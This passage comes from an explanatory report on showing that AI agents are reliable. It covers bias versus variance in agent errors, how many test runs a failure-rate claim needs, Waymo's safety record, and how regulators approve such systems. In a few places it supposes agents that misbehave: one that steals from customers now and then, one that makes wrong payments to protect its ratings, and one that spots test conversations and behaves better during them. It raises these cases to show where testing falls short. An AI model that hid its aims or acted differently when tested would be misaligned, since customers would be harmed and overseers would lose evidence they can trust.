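The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors stayed as random or became more so, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests they learned the goal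 sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

The researchers also averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. They point out that averaging is often impractical for an agent, which can't combine several possible actions once it has taken the first.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. In their summary, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

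### Objections to the "hot mess" account

The essay *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects to the paper's original, unqualified use of the word "incoherent". By the paper's definition, a model that is almost always right is highly incoherent if its few errors are random, and a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent. Neither result matches the ordinary meaning of the word, which concerns whether an agent can pursue a goal. One of the researchers replied that the term had caused a lot of confusion, and the revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence".

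The essay also disputes the emphasis on model size, arguing that in most of the experiments larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models'. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of random error fell with size in four of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein, another of the researchers, answered that this depends on how one weighs the experiments. He apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post but defended the link with length as "extremely robust". The critics have the better case on size, since the results are mixed.

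The link with length is harder to dismiss, but its cause is uncertain even when the question stays the same. Critics have suggested that a short argument can make only one or two answer options look plausible, while a long one can support more. If so, long answers would vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering.

The essay also says the paper assumes away AI systems that deliberately hide their aims. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people don't want. That is true only if the system shows its aim often during the test. Suppose an agent passes a task with probability p, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The average squared error is 1 − p, of which (1 − p)² is bias² and p(1 − p) is variance, so the share due to variance is p. If an agent steals from a customer in one of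 every 100 runs and passes the rest, 99% of its error would be due to variance, even if it stole for the same reason each time.

The experiments also left out the kind of bias that would worry the shop most. Hägele and colleagues believe the training goals for their tasks matched what people wanted reasonably well. Where the two differ, as with a refund agent that learns from customer ratings, they expect the mismatch to cause most of the error as models improve. Their results are good evidence about mistakes on tasks with a known right answer, but little evidence about agents that have learned the wrong aim.

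### Tasks that agents never complete

Agents that use tools often fail more consistently than the "hot mess" account might suggest. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed runs by 22 models on 108 tasks involving software such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. Each model had three attempts at each task. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs, 65.0% ended in three failures, 12.5% in three successes and 22.5% in a mixture. About 85% of all failed runs therefore came from pairs with no successes.

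Three attempts are too few to prove that a model can't do a task, because a model that succeeds 20% of the time will fail three times in a row about half the time. Lee recorded only success or failure, so a model that fails in a different way each time looks the same in the data as one that repeats a mistake. Hägele and colleagues recorded which answer a model gave or which tests its code passed. Success or failure is the right thing to record for a shop deciding whether to allow retries. The shop also needs to know what the failures have in common if it wants to find out whether its agent has a wrong aim.

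Lee then looked at tasks that the same model sometimes completed and sometimes failed. For each task, Lee identified the tools that most of the successful runs used. Failed runs matched this set slightly less closely, and the difference became clear only in the last quarter of a run. After a call to a tool outside the set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. So an agent can go wrong by chance in one run and not another, but once it does, it is more likely to go wrong again in that run.

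Lee estimates that restarting the worst-matching third of runs three quarters of the way through would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points. By that point, however, a refund agent may already have paid the refund.

Similar mistakes also recur across different tasks. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) examines an agent that was supposed to learn from its errors over 500 tasks. It failed 142 of them, and 81% of those failures resembled at least one later failure. About half resembled five or more. Software measured resemblance by comparing written descriptions of the errors, so the figures depend on how similar two descriptions had to be to count as a match. Even so, many of the failures were clearly not isolated.

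Two models can also fail the same test in different ways. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes games whose rules the player has to work out. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory, sometimes because winning the first level had made it confident in a misunderstanding, while GPT-5.5 tended not to settle on any theory. A second attempt seems more likely to help a model that hasn't settled on a theory than one that has settled on a wrong one.

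### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University varied the conditions as well as repeating the runs. The final version of their study, from mid-2026, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks were 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, and each model attempted every task five times under normal conditions.

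The researchers then changed the conditions in three ways. They had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. They simulated faults such as timeouts and server errors in 20% of tool calls. They also changed the format of the data, for example by renaming fields or writing dates differently. To measure robustness, they divided the success rate under the new conditions by the success rate under normal conditions and capped the result at 1.

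Princeton's public tracker showed these ranges in late November 2026:

| Measure | Lowest of 15 agents | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 17% | 80% |
| Same result in repeated runs | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Same kinds of action | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Similar time and cost | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
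| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |

All 15 agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when" and attribute it to unstable planning.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem, so their runs differ more. The agent with the 17% success rate scored 0.80 for getting the same result across runs, mainly because it usually failed.

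Many agents coped better with faults than with a reworded request, possibly because the fault test was milder than it sounds. In the published outline of its code, the test software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery, so only about 2% of all calls would fail for good. Rewording hurt performance more on GAIA than in the airline tasks, where only a few actions make sense. On GAIA, a small misunderstanding can lead an agent to run a different web search.

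The final version also corrects the score for getting the same result across runs. The old formula gave 0 to any task on which the five runs disagreed, whether the agent succeeded four times or three. The corrected formula is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and it gives those two cases 0.36 and 0.04. The new score is calculated from the observed runs, and with only five it tends to overstate consistency. An agent with an even chance of success on each run would average 0.2 instead of 0, since five runs can't split evenly.

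These results show how much agents vary, but not how many of their failures a retry would fix. Rabanser and colleagues leave that question for future research. They used only one software setup per benchmark and turned off random word choice where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent.

In the tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The tracker doesn't include Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra. Some later tests cover newer models but don't separate random from systematic failures. For example, Ruby on Rails (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 completed 52 of 63 programming runs, but readers can't tell from that total whether the 11 failures were on the same tasks.

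On the business tasks of Li and colleagues, about 70% of GPT-6 Astra's failed runs were on tasks it never passed, compared with 14% for Kimi-K3, although the two models had almost the same success rate. Newer agents therefore differ in how much of their failure is systematic, and a shop would have to measure this for the model it plans to use.

### Whether an agent knows when it will fail

Consistent failures are easier to manage if something warns the operator about them. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task, and assessed the ratings in two ways.

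*Calibration* measures how closely an agent's confidence matches its success rate. A perfectly calibrated agent is right in 80% of the cases where it is 80% confident. The score is 1 minus the average gap between the two. The best agent scored 0.93, so its confidence was off by 7 percentage points on average, while the worst agent's was off by 64.

*Discrimination* measures whether the agent is more confident when it has succeeded than when it has failed. The score is the probability that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Random confidence would score 0.5. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which cases to check.

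Recent models are much better calibrated than older ones, especially Anthropic's. Their discrimination has generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse. Even on the airline tasks, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were noticeably more accurate when their confidence was higher. The most accurate agent on the tracker, which succeeds 80% of the time, ties for the lowest discrimination score, 0.54. If a shop had employees review that agent's least confident decisions, they would catch only slightly more mistakes than if they reviewed cases at random.

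The agents also rated themselves after finishing, but the shop needs the warning before it pays. The shop could ask agents for a rating just before each payment, but it would have to test whether those ratings are any better.

### Predicting success instead of steps

The warning can come from outside the agent. Zhou, Casares and colleagues argue in *Predictable artificial intelligence* (2026) that people should be able to foresee where a system will succeed, even if they can't foresee what it will do. Passengers in a self-driving car, for example, need to know before they set off whether it will get them there safely, but they don't need to know every turn the car will make.

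Zhou and colleagues imagine six cars that all perform equally well on average, at 62.5%. One has trouble only on winding roads and another only in fog, so a passenger who knows the route and the weather can tell when to trust them. Two others depend on the conditions in a way too complicated for a simple rule to predict when they will succeed. The researchers would choose one of the predictable cars, and they think developers should put this kind of predictability ahead of performance.

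The two refund agents from the beginning of this section show how much it can help to know where an agent fails. Each makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 requests. Employees can prevent all of the second agent's mistakes by taking over its 100 gift-card refunds. Taking over 100 of the first agent's requests would prevent only about ten mistakes, because employees can't tell in advance which requests will go wrong.

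Forecasting which requests the agent will handle correctly falls between predicting its steps and relying on an average. It gives a safety case a natural operating domain, the requests on which the agent will very probably succeed. But a second system or a person has to make the forecasts, which also need testing, and rare failures provide few examples to learn from. A known weakness also attracts fraud, because someone who discovers that the agent always mishandles gift cards can exploit the mistake every time until the shop notices and fixes it.

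### Measuring harmful errors in real use

Most of this evidence concerns ordinary mistakes on benchmarks, such as a wrong answer to a science question. A safety case also needs to separate random from systematic errors when agents cause harm at work. A company could collect incidents in which its agent paid the wrong person, deleted records or misled a customer. It could then recreate each situation in a test system, with the same model, messages and database, and run the agent at least 30 times. For 200 incidents, that would take at least 6,000 runs.

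If the agent paid the wrong person in 28 of 30 replays, retrying would not fix the problem. If it did so once or not at all, chance probably played a large part in the original incident. Investigators should also record the type and size of the harm in each replay, since an agent that fails every time may still do something different each time.

Replays alone could miss an agent that rarely causes harm but always does so for the same reason. If it causes harm in one run out of 1,000, there is a 97% chance that 30 replays will show no harm. Investigators would also have to compare incidents. Wrong payments scattered among unrelated customers would suggest accidents, but wrong payments that all followed a threat to leave a bad review would suggest that the agent had learned to protect its ratings.

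Such a study could also test the "hot mess" account by comparing short runs with long ones. If that account is right, harm from long runs should recur less often in replays than harm from short runs. The comparison should use incidents of similar difficulty, to avoid the main uncertainty in the original experiments.

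## How much testing an outcome claim needs

Replaying incidents can help explain why an agent failed, but before releasing an agent, a shop needs to know how often it will fail. The claim in the refund agent's example safety case was that fewer than one run in 10,000 sends money to the wrong person or pays more than the policy allows. To support that claim with test results alone, the shop needs about 30,000 runs with no such failures.

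### The rule of three

If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers rule out any failure rate that would give a clean record less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used this formula for driverless cars. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. Conversely, n runs without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Supporting a limit of one failure in 10,000 runs takes 29,956 runs without a failure. Supporting a limit of one failure in a billion hours takes about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years for a single machine.

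The 95% confidence means that an agent that didn't meet the claim would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record. It isn't the probability that the agent meets the claim, which also depends on what people knew about the agent before the test.

The test also fails many good agents. An agent that fails exactly once in 10,000 runs on average has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure, and one that fails a tenth as often still has only a 74% chance. If the shop decides in advance to tolerate one failure, it needs about 47,000 runs, or 63,000 to tolerate two. It also can't keep adjusting the agent and repeating the test until a version passes. If 14 versions all fail once in 10,000 runs, the chance that at least one passes by luck is slightly better than even.

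### Why 300 tasks are not 30,000 trials

A benchmark of 300 tasks, each run 100 times, also produces 30,000 results. But for mistakes that recur on every attempt, like the gift card refunds, only the number of tasks counts, so a test with no failures supports an upper limit of 3/300 on the failure rate, or 1 in 100. This limit also assumes the testers drew the tasks at random from the requests the shop will get.

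When mistakes are only partly tied to particular tasks, the answer depends on the correlation ρ between two runs of the same task. As with voters whose errors overlap, m runs of each of N tasks are worth roughly N × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs:

| Correlation between runs of the same task | Equivalent independent runs | Approximate limit after a clean test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
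| 0.01 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,750 | 1 in 900 |
| 0.5 | 590 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 300 | 1 in 100 |

GPT-6 Astra consistently passed some of Li and colleagues' business tasks and consistently failed others, which implies a correlation of at least 0.7 between runs of the same task. At a correlation of 0.7, 30,000 runs give about as much information as 430 independent runs. Harmful mistakes may be less tied to particular tasks than ordinary failures are, but a test that finds no harmful mistakes can't show this, because we need to observe some to estimate how they are correlated.

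Failures can also cluster in time. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list several reasons: a program's inputs may stay in a region it can't handle, its first error may corrupt its memory, or conditions may get steadily harder. A refund agent, for example, might make a series of mistakes while the payment service is down. Salako and Zhao found that assuming test results are independent sometimes does no harm. In other cases, an assessor who doubts independence should be less confident after a perfect record than after one with a few failures. A perfect record might be one long good stretch, whereas isolated failures suggest that results don't cluster.

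### What engineers concluded in 1993

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a program that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single copy would run for more than a million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

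The two NASA researchers also examined whether engineers could shorten the test by fixing each bug they find and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

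Engineers might instead have three teams write the program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But testing for independence means waiting for shared failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and shared failures happen once in ten million hours, far more often than independence implies. Engineers would probably not see a shared failure in 100 years of testing.

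Butler and Finelli allowed for an exception. A system that receives one input a month, and that engineers can test in a tenth of a second per input, would need only about 16 days of testing. A shop can similarly shorten the testing of a refund agent by running thousands of simulated conversations at once, so the number of runs is no longer the main obstacle for modest claims.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their own work and wrote that once simulated tests are easy to run in large numbers, the main doubt becomes whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that marks the results is right. If the shop's automatic judge misses one bad refund in five, 30,000 runs that look clean support an upper limit on the rate of bad refunds of only one in 8,000.

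Their original paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), reached much the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli by a different route. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after a system has worked for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will last at least another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t),

which is one half when t equals t₀. By the same reasoning, 30,000 clean refunds give only even odds that the next 30,000 will also be clean.

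A good development method doesn't add much certainty either. If a company has used its method on ten products and all ten met their targets, an observer who started with no opinion should give the eleventh an 11/12 chance of succeeding. The remaining chance of failure, about 8%, is far too high for an aircraft.

Such strict targets are not absurd, however. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a system with one critical failure in a billion hours has roughly a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. They also reject the idea that their work set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it.

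### Starting from earlier evidence

Companies know something about a car or an agent before they test it, and *conservative Bayesian inference* is a way to count that knowledge without claiming more than they can justify. A full Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible failure rate. The conservative version needs only a partial statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the agent fails at most once in a million runs". Of all the sets of beliefs that fit this statement, it then uses the one that gives the claim the least support.

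For a clean test, the least favourable case allows only two possibilities. Either the agent exactly meets its target, ε, or it is only just worse than the claimed limit, b. An agent that is only just too unreliable is the hardest kind of bad agent to expose. If θ is the confidence in the target before testing, the confidence in the claim after n clean runs is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

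Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to the claim that driverless cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Their target was a car 100 times safer. The table also applies the formula to the refund agent, with a limit of one failure in 10,000 and a target of one in a million:

| Confidence in the target before testing | Clean refunds needed for 95% confidence | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
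|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51,900 | 476 million |
| 50% | 29,700 | 273 million |
| 90% | 7,500 | 69 million |

The classical formula gives 275 million miles, about as much testing as a person starting with 50% confidence would need. A person starting at 90% needs a quarter as much, but the test then only raises their confidence to 95%, so most of the assurance comes from whatever justified the 90%. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that the method could make the testing feasible if confidence is already relatively high.

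That earlier confidence needs good evidence of its own. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how similar systems have performed and verifying simple safety components that don't rely on machine learning. For the refund agent, a verified limit on payments would justify some confidence that it won't overpay, but the model's high score on a general benchmark would not. The shop also can't use a clean record to claim a failure rate below its original target, because it had no grounds for believing the rate was that low.

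The advantage disappears after a failure. In one example, the claimed rate is about 4 deaths per billion miles and the cars have already caused one death. A standard analysis that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely requires 1.15 billion miles of testing, while the conservative method requires 3.88 billion, even with 90% confidence at the start.

Being cautious in one part of the calculation doesn't guarantee a cautious result. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that if logs record failures but not whether the car braked for no reason or failed to brake, even careful use of them can dangerously overstate the software's reliability. A shop should therefore record whether its agent refused a valid refund or paid an invalid one, because the two mistakes do different kinds of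 harm.

### What Waymo's record supports

Driverless taxis provide the best real test of outcome evidence so far, because they have driven long distances and people already know how often human drivers crash. Waymo reported in September 2026 that, by the end of June, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with human crash rates on surface streets (ordinary roads, not motorways).

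It counted 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less common. For the data up to March 2026, *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) also gives the differences in numbers of crashes. There were few of the worst crashes, and the 94% reduction corresponds to about three instead of 48.

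The intervals in this table are approximate. They follow from the reported figures and treat the human rate as exactly known, so the real uncertainty is greater:

| Type of crash | Miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 270 million | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed | 220 million | 82% | 77–86% |
| Serious injury or death | 220 million | 94% | 82–99% |

Independent figures also show fewer crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes a study of roughly 50 million miles, in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. The mileage is clearly enough to support the claim that Waymo's cars have been in fewer injury crashes than human drivers in these places. The claim about serious injuries also seems sound, although its interval is wide.

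Deaths are rare, so claims about them need more miles. Kalra and Paddock used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's 270 million miles. By the rule of three, a record with no deaths over that distance would only just show that the cars are no deadlier than the average driver. With one death, showing this would take about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles for cars as safe as human drivers.

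The national rate is also a poor comparison because it includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). We don't yet know whether the cars prevent deaths, though fewer serious injuries make it more likely that they do.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), an exchange on an engineering mailing list, a critic called the long testing times in *Driving to Safety* silly. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini replied that *Driving to Safety* is about how to show that a car is safe before mass use, whereas data from a large fleet can only show this afterwards. Waymo calls its crash data "retrospective validation" and uses other methods to decide whether its cars are ready.

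### Why AI agents are harder to test

All these calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Strigini concedes that they normally don't, but considers the calculation useful because a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic. The assumption is even less realistic for AI agents than for cars.

Developers replace models often, and a clean record is direct evidence only about the version tested. Zhao and colleagues extended their method to cover new versions. Suppose the shop started with 90% confidence in its target and has just completed the 7,500 clean runs it needed. It needs about 2,100 more if it is 99% sure that a new version is no worse, but about 19,000 more if it is only 80% sure, which is more than twice the original test. In the second case, it would do better to find separate evidence for the new version than to rely on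 its resemblance to the old one.

Customers change too, and unlike the simulated ones in the tests by Li and colleagues, some of them lie. If 2% of customers lie and the agent wrongly pays one in 100 of those, liars alone cause two bad refunds in 10,000 runs, twice the rate the shop claimed to stay below. Fraudsters are worse because they look for weaknesses, and they may exploit every day a flaw that random testing would reveal once in a million runs. Testers who attack the agent can find such flaws, but the number of failed attacks can't be converted into a failure rate, because a real attacker may try something else.

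The agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars had much simpler software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. If an agent recognises 99% of its test conversations and behaves better in them, only 300 of 30,000 runs show how it treats real customers, so a test with no failures supports a limit of one failure in 100. If it recognises them all, the test provides no direct evidence. Replaying real conversations makes recognition harder, but the shop can't know how many of its tests the agent still recognises.

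### Success half the time

Capability scores don't show that a model is reliable, though people sometimes read them that way. In November 2026, METR reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. This is a large increase from about an hour in March 2025, but a 50% success rate is still too low for work such as handling a shop's payments.

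If the risk of failure is the same for each minute of a task, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about 23 minutes, 99.9% on tasks of 2.3 minutes, and 99.99% on tasks of 14 seconds. Real models may do much better or worse, since some short tasks contain traps and some long ones are routine, and which is the case can't be determined from the horizon alone. Showing a 99.9% success rate at any particular length would take about 3,000 runs without a failure on independent tasks of that length.

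Progress could close the gap fairly quickly. METR found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued and the assumption of constant risk held, models would succeed 99.9% of the time on 27-hour tasks in just under three years. The shop would still have to test whether its own agent had reached that level.

### Ways to need fewer trials

Many developers would say they don't need to prove such low failure rates before release, because they can limit the harm each failure does, release the agent gradually and watch for problems. These measures all help, but some help much more than others.

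Limiting the harm a mistake can do is the most effective way to reduce the testing needed. Suppose the shop accepts an average loss of one cent per run. If a mistake can cost $1,000, the agent may fail only once in 100,000 runs, and the shop needs 300,000 clean trials to show this. A $100 cap on refunds reduces that to 30,000. UK nuclear regulators took a similar approach. Littlewood and Strigini report that the regulators never assumed in their guidance that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms as well.

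The shop could test the agent and a guard separately and multiply their failure rates only if the two fail independently, an assumption that Butler and Finelli said nobody could confirm by testing. If the agent attempts a forbidden payment once in 1,000 runs and the guard independently misses one forbidden payment in 1,000, bad payments should happen once in a million runs. The shop could then test each part with about 3,000 trials instead of testing the whole with three million. But if the guard misses exactly the payments that confuse the agent, the failure rate could be as high as one in 1,000. Multiplying is therefore risky when the guard is another language model. With a simple payment cap, the shop doesn't need to multiply, because engineers can verify that the cap blocks every payment above the limit.

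Gradual release limits how much can go wrong at once. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) describes a version for driverless cars called "confidence bootstrapping", in which companies start with limited use and let safe operation justify wider use, while a conservative calculation limits the risk along the way. However, by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a shop with no other evidence that doubles its total number of runs after each clean stage has only a 50% chance of getting through the next stage without a failure. The shop is still testing its agent, but on customers. That may be acceptable for a $40 refund, which the shop can correct, but not for an agent whose first serious failure could kill someone.

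Monitoring is useful mainly for detecting changes after release, but its value depends on how much the shop checks. Suppose an update raises the rate of bad refunds to one in 1,000 and the agent handles 1,000 requests a day. If the shop checks every payment accurately, it will probably notice within a few days. If employees review a random 1%, they will need 100 days on average to find the first bad refund, and by then there will have been about 100.

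A monitor that intervenes also makes the record harder to interpret. Salako and Muhammad note that if a car brakes and nothing happens, this doesn't show that it needed to brake. Similarly, when a monitor blocks a refund, the shop has to find out whether the refund would have been wrong before it can count the case for or against the agent.

### Comparing tests with real use

The most useful evidence would be a record of how well test results predict failures after release. Littlewood and Strigini mention that some companies had already made such predictions for ordinary software and confirmed them in later use. Developers of AI agents could do the same by publishing an upper limit for each type of harm before release, then counting real failures by the same definition. Customers don't complain about refunds they shouldn't have received, so independent reviewers would need to check a random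 sample of apparently successful runs.

If 60 releases each came with a 95% upper limit on the failure rate, about three at most should exceed their limit. Checking a limit of one in 10,000 would take many more than 10,000 real runs per release, which a large shop might handle in a few weeks. The comparison between promised limits and actual failure rates should separate the first weeks from later months, to show whether changes in customers and fraudsters make the tests outdated. It should also include real conversations replayed as tests, because an agent that does better in the replays than in real use may be recognising them.

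If real failure rates were consistently about three times the test rates, developers could correct for that by running three times as many trials. But if the real rate matched the test rate for one release and was 100 times higher for the next, even 30,000 clean runs would be weak evidence of how the agent will treat customers.

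## What evidence regulators could accept

A shop can let an AI agent pay refunds without approval, but makers of driverless cars, medical software and aircraft systems need approval first. The authorities that grant it have therefore had to decide what evidence to accept for machine-learning systems whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

### Driverless cars

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally while nobody controls or monitors it. Ministers must publish safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than Waymo's comparison with human drivers in general, whose crash record includes drunk and drowsy drivers. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. Running a red light therefore counts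 against a car even if it arrives safely, but the Act doesn't demand a perfect record. An authorisation can restrict the car to certain roads or conditions. The Act became law in May 2024, and the government aims to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

The first global rules for fully autonomous cars were adopted on 24 June 2026. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), officials expect them to enter into force in January 2027. A manufacturer must provide evidence that its system "poses no unreasonable risk", have its safety management audited, record safety data and keep monitoring the cars in use. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the main evidence as a safety case, backed by tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads.

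The draft sets no single performance figure that every car must reach, as the law firm Sidley points out in its commentary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A session report on GlobalAutoRegs likewise describes rules that rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on tests with a fixed pass mark. Assessors therefore have to judge what risk is reasonable.

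How much one assessor's judgement matters depends on the country. The UN adopted the same rules under two international agreements, from 1958 and 1998. Under the 1958 agreement, a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks, so a lenient authority could let a weak safety case through for all of them. The United States, Canada and China adopted the rules under the 1998 agreement, which doesn't oblige countries to accept each other's approvals.

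### Medical software and aircraft

Medical software poses a different problem, because its manufacturer may want to improve it after approval. In the United States, a significant change to a medical device normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, the law has let manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan* with their original application. Once the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

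FDA guidance, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that a manufacturer's plan for changing a device have three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke on brain scans. Its plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new scanners, but release the new version only if it finds at least as many strokes as the old one, with no more false alarms, on images kept back for testing. The manufacturer couldn't use the plan to add tumour detection, because that would give the device a new purpose.

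Doctors still can't predict what the program will find on a scan, but the FDA knows in advance how the program may change. A shop could write a similar plan for its refund agent, listing the tests a new model must pass before it replaces the old one.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) stays closer to aviation's traditional idea of predictability. Its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning is non-binding guidance. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. Developers must define the operating domain, show that their training data represent it, and verify the trained model before and after they install it on the aircraft's computer. The paper doesn't cover models that keep learning in service, so the approved model is fixed, even though engineers can't trace its behaviour line by line to requirements as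 they do under DO-178C. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first formal proposal for such rules.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Four of its articles bear directly on how to assure an agent:

- Article 9 requires a risk-management process throughout the system's life, with tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the developer has defined in advance.
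- Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.
- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in these respects throughout the system's life.

"Consistent" in Article 15 refers to the level of performance, so an agent that takes different steps in every run could still comply. Article 14 also requires developers to help overseers stay aware that they may rely too much on the system. This is sensible, since reviewers approved many dangerous requests in the studies of approval fatigue, but awareness alone probably won't prevent overreliance.

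Under the original Act, most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk anyway, because the Act's list doesn't mention refunds. The shop mainly has to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system.

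The five sets of rules differ in what they rely on most:

| Rules | Predictable steps | Reliable outcomes | Limits | Sound process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | No, though the car must obey traffic law | Main basis | Authorised roads and conditions | Yes |
| UN driving rules | No | No unreasonable risk | Conditions covered by the safety case | Main basis |
| FDA change plans | Only for changes to the device | Tests with set pass marks | Approved purpose and changes | Main basis |
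| EASA guidance | Partly, through a fixed model | Performance in the operating domain | Human authority and operating domain | Main basis |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | Declared accuracy and set thresholds | Human power to stop the system | Main basis |

Most regulators rely mainly on a sound process, which is only indirect evidence of safety. Littlewood and Strigini showed that even a method with an unbroken record of success leaves real doubt about the next product. Regulators seem to accept this doubt because they combine the process with tests, limits and monitoring after release.

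### How people get permission to be unpredictable

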